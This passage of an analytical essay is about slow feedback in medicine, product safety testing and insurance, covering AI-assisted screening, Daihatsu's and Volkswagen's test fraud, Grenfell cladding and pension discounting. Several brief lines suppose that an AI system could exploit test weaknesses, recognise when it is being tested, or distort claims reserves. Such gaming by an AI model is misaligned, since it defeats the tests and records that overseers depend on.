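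Confirming a drug's benefit after accelerated approval has commonly taken three years or more. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and later gained regular approval. Drugs with a large benefit in the confirmatory trial were confirmed sooner, while those that seemed to offer little benefit or raised safety concerns at the start took longer. Finished trials therefore tend to make the programme look better than it is, because weaker drugs are more likely to be still awaiting confirmation. Some failures take years to emerge. The FDA approved Tazverik for a rare sarcoma and a type of lymphoma in 2020. Both approvals ended in June 2026, after a confirmatory trial found a safety problem, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

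In December 2022, Congress responded to late confirmatory trials by letting the FDA require that such a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, explains how it would use this power. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA announces draft guidance on accelerated approval*, the agency may in some cases want the trial to have finished recruiting patients, though it may make exceptions for some rare diseases. An earlier draft had already ruled out accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible, according to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*.

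According to a May 2026 column in Clinical Leader, the reason for insisting on an early start is that trials begun before approval are more likely to finish on time. Starting early does not shorten the time a drug takes to affect survival, but it removes the delay between approval and the first patient's enrolment. Patients are also often less willing to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor.

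### AI and the mammograms

Breast screening has an early measure, the number of cancers that radiologists find on mammograms (breast X-rays), and a late outcome, the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. In each case, the radiologist may have missed the cancer, or it may have grown quickly after the scan.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

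| Report | Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first 80,033 women | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025, all women | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| January 2026, all women | Interval cancers within two years | 1.55 | 1.76 |

A trial of AI-supported mammography screening published its main result almost five years after the first woman enrolled. In its first report, the difference in cancer detection narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work. By the second report, radiologists working with AI were finding 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the main result, which was 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed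 between screenings) in the AI group, though the true difference could lie anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI passed the trial's test, set in advance, because this range ruled out an increase of more than 20%.

The early and late results both favor AI, but the early difference is much larger. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. If all the additional cancers found with AI had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more. Most of the additional cancers would either have appeared after the two years or never have harmed the woman, a case doctors call overdiagnosis.

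The difference matters because treatment for a harmless tumour does only harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the additional cancers point to a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will be a better test. If AI merely found the cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

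Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, also rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But overdiagnosis raises sensitivity too. If AI had found the same 76 additional cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%.

Many headlines about MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, reported fewer aggressive cancers between screenings. There were 43 with AI and 59 without, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. A trial would need over a million women to show reliably that AI reduces cancers between screenings (interval cancers) by 12%, because fewer than two in every thousand women develop one. Deaths from breast cancer are even rarer in the first years after screening, and MASAI has not reported on them.

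The software also changes faster than the outcomes arrive. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared later, between screenings, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. A buyer who looked only at cancers found at screening would have seen an improvement that did not extend to the cancers that radiologists had not found.

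### What happens to the doctors

AI can also change how well people work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients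 before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on the days they used AI. AI seemed to help when those days were compared with days without it, but the clinics were doing no better, and possibly worse, than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, since the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it and may have become less attentive.

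The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take patients off the waiting list, and the number of examinations almost doubled. That changed the mix of patients and may have tired the doctors. The largest drop was at the clinic that had started with the highest rate, as would be expected if its earlier result was partly luck. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

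In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues agree that doctors' skills may shift but argue that this need not be harmful. They suggest that doctors who trust the software to spot growths might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. The Polish researchers replied that their work was a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

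A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven beginners, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. That last figure did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for the patients the beginners saw.

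The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of attention may fade once the software is gone. That would do little to help a hospital that uses AI permanently and needs its staff to notice when the software fails. The studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, included 13 and 19 doctors, too few to settle the question, and neither followed patients long enough to count cancers.

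### Tools on sale before the outcomes are known

Hospitals could buy AI for breast screening well before January 2026. Transpara has clearance in the United States and Europe, and *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes several commercial systems. Much of the evidence it cites comes from studies in which radiologists read a fixed set of mammograms with and without AI. In one, they caught 86% of cancers with AI and 83% without it. MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), so earlier buyers had no randomised evidence on interval cancers.

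The main evidence for AI in colonoscopy is still the detection rate. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised it by 8.1 percentage points, but studies of routine practice have often found no gain. The evidence linking detection to later cancer comes largely from comparing doctors with one another, and a doctor who finds more growths because of AI may be finding different ones. Pedersen and colleagues mention the criticism that AI mainly adds tiny polyps that rarely become dangerous. Trial-level evidence is meant to expose such a failure, if it exists.

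The maker of a drug with accelerated approval must at least run a confirmatory trial. Most medical AI enters the US market by a route that requires a device to be about as safe and effective as one already on sale, and its makers normally have no duty to run such a trial. Whether anyone checks the late outcome then depends on researchers and public funders, as it did in Sweden.

### Profile

Death registers are medicine's most independent record, and statisticians can monitor them continuously. Even Harold Shipman, a British GP who murdered many of his patients, could falsify the causes of their deaths but not the deaths themselves. But a register contains no comparison group.

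| | Hospital treatment | Drugs judged by surrogates | Cancer screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Days to a month for deaths after surgery | Ten months in CAST; often three years or more for cancer drugs | Two years for interval cancers; a decade or more for most of the effect on deaths |
| Comparable outcomes | Perhaps fifty operations a year for one surgeon; thousands nationally | Hundreds to thousands of patients per trial, but few trials per type of drug | Tens of thousands of women a year, but fewer than two interval cancers per thousand |
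| Ambiguity | Moderate, since some patients arrive sicker than others | Low in a randomised trial with a placebo; high in ordinary practice | High for whether an additional cancer found was dangerous; lower for interval cancers |
| Independence of the record | High for deaths; lower for causes and surgeons' own logs | High for deaths; lower for surrogates that the manufacturer's trial measures | High for interval cancers that doctors diagnose later; lower for cancers found with the AI's help |

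## Safety testing of manufactured products

Most patients who take a drug eventually show how well it works, but most cars never have a serious crash and most buildings never burn. A product can therefore fall short of its safety standard and still serve its owners well for decades. Manufacturers crash cars and burn sample walls before selling the products, and regulators, buyers and builders rely on the test records as an indicator of the outcome, which is how the product behaves in a real accident. If a record is false, years may pass before anything contradicts it.

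### How a safety margin hides a defect

Engineers usually make a product stronger than its job requires, and they call the difference a safety margin. Suppose a bracket never carries more than 100 kilograms, the standard requires it to hold 200, and the manufacturer designs it to hold 250. The manufacturer then switches to a cheaper alloy, which lowers the bracket's limit to 150, and somebody copies the old test result into the new file. The bracket fails the standard, but none break in use, so counting failures will never reveal the defect.

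A product's safety margin protects users but also hides defects. If a test record falsely says that a bracket holds 250 kilograms, years of lighter use without a break make the record look trustworthy. Another engineer may then rely on it to hang a 180-kilogram load, which the bracket may not hold. Unlike an accounting fraud, which usually runs short of cash eventually, a false test record takes no money to maintain.

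### Daihatsu's false test reports

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that its staff had rigged side-collision tests on four models for foreign markets by cutting notches into the back of a plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The cars on sale had no such notches. Daihatsu's independent committee (2023) interviewed 147 people and surveyed almost 3,700. It found 174 irregularities, the oldest from 1989, 34 years before the admission. They became more frequent from 2014. In its *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), Toyota said it had been selling more Daihatsu-built models since 2013 and regretted the burden this may have placed on the company.

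Of the 174 irregularities, 143 were false entries in the reports Daihatsu submitted for approval. In another 28, staff altered the test car or the equipment. In side-collision tests on several models, for example, Daihatsu reported results for an unfinished airbag system, which staff had set off with a timer because the control unit that should have sensed the impact was not ready.

Staff generally believed that the cars were safe. In some pedestrian-protection tests, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, but staff recorded a permitted speed, which spared them an explanation to the examiners. They saw no danger in this because a faster impact is harder to pass. In speedometer tests, they falsified the tyre pressure, entering the one the rules required instead of the one in the test report, because past tests suggested that it made no difference.

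In June 2024, Japan's transport ministry finished checking 45 car models and four engines, and found that all the engines and 42 of the models met the standards. The other three models, versions of one small truck sold under the Daihatsu, Toyota and Mazda names, failed the standard for fuel leaks after a rear collision. Daihatsu said in a statement carried by Automotive World that it knew of no accidents related to the fault.

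Daihatsu's own checks were less reliable. In December 2023, it told the transport ministry (MLIT) that 141 of the 142 irregularities it had found in vehicles approved for Japan did not affect compliance. Toyota said that the testing company TÜV Rheinland Japan had confirmed the validity of such checks. Over the next three weeks, ministry inspectors found 14 irregularities that Daihatsu had not reported. The one case that Daihatsu had flagged concerned two other models, whose doors might lock in a side impact and delay a rescue. MLIT's recall notice, *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2024), covers 322,740 of these vehicles.

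Accident statistics would have been unlikely to reveal that fault. Suppose each car normally had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a crash in which a locked door caused a death. The recalled cars would then have about three such deaths in ten years, and a fault that doubled the risk would add three more. Investigators would also have to distinguish locked doors from doors that the crash had jammed.

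Employees were also slow to report the false tests. Since 2013, one department had run many of the crash tests, written the internal reports and filled in the forms for the regulator. The committee found almost no hint of the false tests in the 1,968 employee reports to Daihatsu's hotline between January 2011 and June 2023. In 2022, the company sent about 60% of the hotline cases it investigated back to the department concerned. Daihatsu (2023) at first described the April disclosure as an internal report, but the committee concluded that a report to an outside body had revealed the false tests.

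### Other carmakers

After the Daihatsu case, the ministry told 85 vehicle and parts manufacturers to examine their own applications for approval. The ministry's expert panel (2024) reports that Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki then admitted irregularities. Toyota named seven models and said in July 2024 that it had found nothing more, but inspectors discovered problems with another seven. According to the minutes of the panel's June 2024 meeting, one member observed that old misconduct had come to light only because the ministry ordered companies to look for it.

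In an earlier scandal, unqualified staff had carried out final checks on new cars, and managers had ordered those staff off the line on days when inspectors visited. The ministry responded with unannounced inspections. It had also tightened its rules after a fuel-economy scandal in 2016, and did so again after Hino, a lorry maker in the Toyota group, admitted in 2022 that it had falsified emissions data. Hino's engineers had been faking data for about 20 years, according to IET's *Toyota unit reveals it faked emissions data for 20 years*. None of these reforms exposed the Daihatsu records.

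### Volkswagen's accurate certificates

From 2008, Volkswagen committed fraud by selling diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used clues such as steering position, speed and air pressure. A car on a test bench follows a fixed speed pattern while nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

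The official test results for Volkswagen's diesel cars could be accurate and still mislead everyone about how much the cars polluted on the road. Drivers had no way of noticing the excess pollution, which harmed other people. Researchers at MIT and Harvard later estimated that it had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States by 2015. Nobody could have identified those deaths among the roughly 2.5 million that occur in the country each year.

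The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, expected American diesel cars to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three of them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In May 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

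Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California regulators tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception to the regulators in September 2015, after they threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. The fraud had lasted about seven years, including more than a year after the measurements became public. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

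Japan's ministry now uses the same method, fitting portable equipment to approved diesel cars and comparing their emissions on the road with the limits. Crash protection can't be checked as cheaply, because each test destroys a car.

### Fire tests for walls that rarely burn

In June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry found that the fire spread rapidly mainly because of the cladding, which was made of aluminium panels with a plastic core. Plastic foam insulation behind the panels contributed. These materials had been on the building for only about a year, but manufacturers had been gathering evidence to support the use of such materials for much longer.

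English guidance generally kept combustible insulation off buildings taller than 18 metres. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* describes an exception for walls that passed a fire test on a large mock-up of the complete wall. A pass applied only to the combination of materials tested. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* recounts how the insulation maker Kingspan passed one such test in 2005 with a wall containing its K15 product, then sold K15 for tall buildings in general. The Grenfell inquiry concluded that Kingspan knew it could not honestly do so, and that it had created a "spurious market".

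Kingspan's competitor Celotex had heard that K15 was earning about £15 million a year and wanted a share, according to the New Statesman (2020). It renamed an existing product RS5000 and tested a wall containing it in 2014. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that the wall also contained fire-resistant boards "placed in critical positions to ensure that it passed". The test report left them out. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, was complicit. According to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*, Celotex advertised RS5000 as acceptable above 18 metres and admitted only in small print that the test covered a whole system. Celotex was therefore entering a market that Kingspan's misleading claim had opened, and imitating the kind of evidence Kingspan had used.

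The cladding had a similar history. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024) reports that the manufacturer, Arconic, relied on a 1997 test of an earlier panel with a different core and coating. In July 2006, its UK sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues by email that the certificate did not cover the panels on sale. He also admitted that the company had sent customers certificates for the wrong products to see whether that would satisfy them. Arconic apparently arranged no new British test of the panel. A commercial body certified it in January 2008, and in April 2014 Arconic sent that certificate to Grenfell Tower's cladding contractor, which forwarded it to the main contractor and the architects.

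Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled anyone, according to The Echo's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?*. Celotex says in Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* that the wall it advertised met the safety criteria in later independent tests. Those results would support the advertised design, but they would not make the 2014 report accurate, and Grenfell Tower had a different wall.

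Celotex began the review that led to those later tests only after the fire. Similar insulation had been on tall buildings for years without incident, but few of those walls had ever faced a serious fire, so this record was not evidence of a safety margin.

### What exposed the records

| Record | Began | Exposed | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daihatsu's test reports | 1989 | April 2023 | 34 years | A report to an outside body |
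| Volkswagen's emissions results | 2008 | September 2015 | 7 years | Measurements on the road |
| Claims for Kingspan K15 | 2005 | After June 2017 | At least 12 years | A fatal fire and the inquiry |
| Arconic's certificate | January 2008 | After June 2017 | At least 9 years | The same fire and inquiry |
| Celotex's test report | 2014 | After June 2017 | At least 3 years | The same fire and inquiry |

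The product's ordinary performance did not expose the record in any of these cases. Celotex's record was exposed soonest because a disaster happened shortly after the test. As with software security flaws, the table includes only cases that somebody eventually found.

Ordinary use can expose a severe defect. The Japanese company Takata pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to fraud involving false test data on its airbag inflators. By then, bursting inflators had killed drivers in crashes they should have survived. But people have to be hurt before a defect comes to light this way, and even then carmakers took years to recall the inflators.

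The ministry's panel recommended testing cars taken from the production line, as American and European authorities already do for emissions. It also suggested fewer inspections for companies whose internal controls earned good ratings, so inspectors could concentrate on the others. This makes sense when inspectors are scarce, but Daihatsu's good paperwork and clean accident record would have made it look low-risk too. TÜV Rheinland's *Japan* reports that the ministry has since amended its approval rules based on the panel's work.

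### If software keeps the records

At the panel's August 2024 meeting, a member proposed using digital technology to make misconduct visible and, eventually, to take people out of the process. Recording measurements directly would have prevented many of Daihatsu's false entries. If a gauge had sent the tyre pressure straight to the file, staff under deadline pressure could not have typed in a more favourable figure.

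The Volkswagen case shows the limit of this remedy, because the company's official results could be misleading without anyone changing a number. An AI system that helps design a product and is rewarded when the product passes tests could find a similar way to pass without anyone intending it, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weaknesses in METR's programming tasks.

Handing test records to AI would also remove some of the people who might report misconduct. At Daihatsu, one outside report was enough to expose it. If copies of a single model wrote and checked every test report, they might all make the same choice. But human insiders took 34 years to expose Daihatsu, and Southgate's warning changed nothing at Arconic. If investigators had the original model and records it could not alter, they could rerun the model on old tests thousands of times, which they cannot do with an employee.

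Independent testing depends least on anyone's honesty. Someone must test the product as customers receive it, in conditions its maker did not choose. If the product includes an AI system, that system must also be unable to tell that the product is being tested.

### Profile

| | Crash protection | Vehicle emissions | Fire safety of building products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Years to decades, and only if a suitable crash occurs | Minutes if somebody measures on the road; years for harm to health | Until a serious fire, which may never come |
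| Comparable outcomes | Millions of cars, but very few crashes that test a particular fault | Every journey, though few people measure any | Very few severe fires, in buildings that differ |
| Ambiguity | High, since speed, collision angle and driver also affect injuries | Low for measured emissions; very high for illness and death | High at first, since several materials burn together |
| Independence of the record | Low for manufacturers' own tests; high for regulators' tests of production cars | Low where software can recognise the test; high for unannounced road measurements | Low where the manufacturer designs the test wall and pays the laboratory; high for a public inquiry |

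## Pensions, long-term insurance and investment

Pension funds and some insurers take in money decades before they have to pay most of it out. Until then, people judge them by an estimate of what their promises will eventually cost. That estimate depends on assumptions that may take a generation to prove wrong.

### What £100 in thirty years costs today

Suppose a fund promises a worker £100 in 30 years. To value the promise, an actuary (a specialist in this kind of estimate) works out what sum would grow to £100 by then. This is called discounting:

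*V* = *C*/(1 + *i*)^*t*

Here *V* is the value today, *C* is the payment, *i* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years. At 7% the promise costs about £13 today, and at 4% about £31. The lower rate more than doubles the liability, although the worker receives £100 either way.

The funded ratio, which is the fund's assets divided by this liability, changes too. A fund holding £13 for this worker would report a ratio of about 100% at 7% and 43% at 4%. Actuaries also have to assume how long members will live. Insurers must guess how many customers will lapse, meaning they stop paying premiums and give up their policies, often without getting any money back.

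If the actuary assumes 7% and the investments earn only 4%, the accounts show it fairly soon, with the funded ratio falling to 87% after five years and 75% after ten. But returns are erratic, and trustees can reasonably hope that a good decade will follow a bad one. Suppose a fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is plausible for a fund invested mostly in shares. It would take 64 years, longer than a career, for a three-point shortfall in the average return to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The returns arrive every year and anyone can check them, so the delay comes almost entirely from ambiguity.

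### The dispute over American public pensions

Most US states promise their employees a yearly pension based on age, years of service and late-career salary. Actuaries have traditionally discounted these promises at the expected return on the fund's investments, about 8% in the 2000s.

The finance professors Novy-Marx and Rauh (2009) objected to the traditional method in *The Liabilities and Risks of State-Sponsored Pension Plans*. They treat a pension promise as a debt that taxpayers owe. A state has to pay it almost regardless of what happens to the stock market, so in their view the right discount rate is close to the yield on safe government bonds. Someone who owes £100 does not owe less because he has put his savings into shares. Shares earn more on average because they can also lose a lot, and taxpayers bear that loss. The traditional method also rewards funds for taking risk. A fund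 that moves from bonds to shares and raises its expected return from 6% to 7% cuts the reported cost of our £100 promise by a quarter on the same day, before it has earned anything.

Defenders of the traditional method reply that actuaries choose the discount rate to set contributions, not to price a debt. A state will not close down, so it can wait out a bad decade. If shares do earn 7% over the long run, contributions based on bond yields would overcharge today's taxpayers and leave a surplus to later ones. Bond yields also move a great deal, so a state's contributions would swing for reasons that have little to do with its pensions.

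The professors have the stronger case on how much a state owes. The expected return is a reasonable basis for planning only if somebody also reports the chance of missing it. In *The Intergenerational Transfer of Public Pension Promises*, Novy-Marx and Rauh (2008) estimated a 50% chance that state plans would be short by more than $750 billion in 15 years, and a 25% chance that the shortfall would be at least $1.75 trillion, both in 2005 dollars. At the time, governments were describing the plans as almost fully funded.

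The choice of discount rate still greatly affects the estimated shortfall. Using Treasury bond yields averaging 2.77%, a paper from the Hoover Institution (2017) put the shortfall at $3.8 trillion for pensions that public employees had already earned. This was nearly three times what the plans reported, but no pensioner's payment changed as a result. States have since lowered their assumed returns to around 7% on average. If that is still too high, most of the people who chose it will have retired before anyone can be sure.

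### Long-term care insurance

In the American market for long-term care insurance, the assumptions did fail. These policies pay for nursing homes or for help at home. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Long-Term Care Insurance* reports that people typically buy them in their 50s or 60s and often pay premiums for more than twenty years. To set a premium that they expected to stay level for life, insurers had to guess how many customers would let their policies lapse, how much care the others would need, and how much the invested premiums would earn.

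*Long-Term Care Insurance* (Eaton, 2016), a study for the Society of Actuaries, compared the average assumptions that six insurers used for new policies in different years.

| | New policies in 2000 | New policies in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers expected to lapse each year, after the early years | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Expected return on investments | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Expected cost of claims | Baseline | About 54% higher |
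| Premium | Baseline | 115% higher |

The small change in the lapse rate compounds over time. Leaving deaths aside, 57 of every 100 customers would still have their policies after 20 years at the first rate and 87 at the second, so about 50% more people could make a claim. Lower returns did similar damage, because covering a payment due in 20 years takes about 41% more money today at a 4.6% return than at 6.4%.

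Insurers could have counted lapses within a few years. Claims took much longer to appear, because most people who need long-term care need it in their 80s. Eaton found that by 2014 insurers had 70 times as much data on claims at the oldest ages as in 2000, when they were selling policies with very little idea of what the policies would cost them.

There were early signs, however. In June 2000, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that two insurers, Conseco and Penn Treaty, had shocked elderly customers with premium increases, according to *Lapse-supported pricing* (2000), a commentary on relying on lapses to keep premiums down. Sales still grew, peaking at 754,000 individual policies in 2002, but had fallen to 57,000 by 2018.

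ThinkAdvisor (2017) reports that Penn Treaty had about 250,000 policies at its peak in 2000. Regulators put it into receivership in January 2009. Judge Leavitt's opinion in the case, *In Re* (2021), attributed the insolvency largely to generous, underpriced policies from before 2001. For example, the company had not expected so many assisted living facilities to open, which led more people to claim. Yet in 2010 Penn Treaty and its subsidiary had cash flow of about $277 million and paid $236 million in claims without selling any assets, so a customer who checked only whether claims were being paid would have seen no problem.

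Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner asked to liquidate Penn Treaty in October 2009. A court refused in 2012, according to NOLHGA's *Company Insolvencies*, and agreed only in March 2017. By then the company needed reserves of $3.8 billion but had assets of $337 million. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *PA Insurance Commissioner Announces Court Approval of Liquidation of Penn Treaty* (2017) reported that premiums would have had to rise by more than 300% on average to rescue the company.

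The customers' own losses come even later. State guaranty associations, which other insurers pay for, took over the policies, but most cap what one person can receive at $300,000. About 43,200 customers had policies with benefits above their state's limit. Only 25 of them had reached the limit by June 2019, and 300 had by March 2021. That year, Leavitt refused to let the liquidator spend the company's remaining assets on claims above the limits. So people who bought policies in the 1990s may find out in the 2030s how much the mistake cost them.

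General Electric (GE) had mostly taken on this risk from other insurers. It kept the business when it sold most of its insurance operations between 2004 and 2006, and took on no new business after 2008. In January 2018 it announced a charge of $6.2 billion after tax and said it would put about $15 billion into reserves over seven years. Its chief executive, John Flannery, said in the announcement that the portfolio had been closed to new business "for more than a decade". Fox Business' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake* (2018) cites an estimate of $10.5 billion in pre-tax charges across the industry in the preceding years.

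At the end of 2018, most of the claims on GE's policies were still to come. The average policyholder was 77, and only 7% of the 274,000 policies were paying out, according to GE's *Insurance teach-in* (2019), a presentation to investors. In its 2018 review, GE adopted less favourable assumptions, mainly about future care, which added about $2 billion to its liabilities. It also raised its discount rate from 5.67% to 6.04%, largely because it planned to buy higher-yielding investments. The higher rate cut its liabilities by $1.9 billion, leaving a charge of only $82 million.

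GE had reduced its current liability based on investments it had yet to make, which is what Novy-Marx and Rauh objected to in public pensions. GE argued that its reserves were well supported, and its plan was not reckless, since it held far fewer risky assets than its peers. But the liability was sensitive to GE's assumptions. By GE's own estimates, a discount rate a quarter of a point lower would have added $1 billion, and assuming no improvement in old people's health would have added $3.7 billion.

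The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that from 2015 to 2017 GE lowered its projections of future claims while the cost of current claims was rising, and that it did not tell investors about the uncertainty. In December 2020 GE paid $200 million to settle these and other charges, without admitting or denying them.

Eaton was optimistic about newer policies. In his model, policies from 2000 had a 40% chance of needing a premium increase, based on what insurers knew at the time, and those from 2014 had a 10% chance. The reasoning is sensible, because lapse rates can't fall below zero and insurers have far more data. But the model leaves out disappointing investment returns and assumes that, apart from chance, the future will resemble the past. Buyers of the 2014 policies will learn in the 2030s and 2040s whether 10% was about right.

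### Claims that settle in a year and claims that take ten

Some insurance gives feedback faster than this. Insurers publish claims-development tables, which show how much they had paid on each year's cover after one year, two years and so on. The figures below are rough averages for American insurers.

| Share of the eventual claims paid by the end of | Home insurance | General liability insurance |
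|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | About 70% | Under 10% |
| Year 2 | Over 90% | About 20% |
| Year 4 | Nearly all | About half |
| Year 10 | All | About 90% |

An insurer that sets its prices too low will usually know within a year or two in home insurance, but in liability insurance it may sell underpriced policies for another four or five years before it finds out. A homeowner notices storm damage the next morning, while somebody injured by a faulty product may take years to realise it and sue, and the court case takes years more. Insurers call home insurance short-tail business and this kind of liability insurance long-tail. Asbestos has the longest tail, and insurers are still paying for illnesses under liability policies sold before the mid-1980s.

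Insurers can't wait that long to publish accounts, so they extrapolate. If in the past they had paid 10% of the eventual cost of liability claims by the end of the first year, they multiply the first-year payments on new claims by ten to estimate the total. They subtract what they have already paid and set aside the rest as a reserve for future payments.

This works as long as the speed of payment doesn't change. Suppose an insurer hands its claims to an AI system that disputes more of them, and pays £8 million in the first year instead of the usual £10 million. The forecast drops from £100 million to £80 million. If the disputes only delay the payments, the insurer still owes £100 million, and the apparent saving of £20 million will disappear over the next several years. Actuaries look for this problem by counting the claims that remain open. That check is weaker if the same AI system decides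 when a claim is open and estimates what each claim will cost.

### How long fraud lasts

The cases so far involved mistakes or, at worst, convenient assumptions. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 deliberate frauds that people committed against their own employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

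Fraud went undetected longer when the people committing it controlled the records. Financial statement fraud had a median duration of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight for those by ordinary employees. The median loss rose from $40,000 for frauds caught within six months to over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, about three times as many as any other method. An outside tip also exposed the false crash tests at Daihatsu.

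These are only the frauds that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how many go undetected. It uses the collapse in 2002 of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients needed new auditors, who had good reason to expose any fraud they inherited, and more frauds came to light at these companies than at comparable ones. From the difference, the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American listed companies are normally detected, and that around 10% of such companies commit securities fraud in any given year. The true share detected could be lower, since the new auditors may have missed some frauds too. The estimate would also be wrong if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, but the economists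 checked for this and found no sign of it.

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows how long a scheme can last when the fund's manager writes the only records its clients see. For years, Madoff sent clients statements showing steady gains of roughly 10% a year from trades he never made. He paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, like the automated adviser in Christiano's story. He said the fraud began in the early 1990s, but investigators suspected it began earlier. It ended in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to ask for billions of dollars he did not have. Their statements at the time showed a total of about $65 billion.

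The fraud was not well hidden. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, tried to reproduce Madoff's returns, concluded that they were impossible and first wrote to the SEC in 2000. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never checked Madoff's trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave them the number of his account at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares, and expected to be caught. Nobody asked the clearing house what was in the account. One phone call would have exposed a fraud that had been running since the early 1990s.

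### Whether market prices bring the news forward

Economists can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that investors do not have to wait thirty years, because a company's share price falls as soon as enough of them expect a loss. Short sellers have a particular reason to look for losses, because they borrow shares, sell them and profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. On this view, market prices are an early and fairly independent indicator of distant outcomes.

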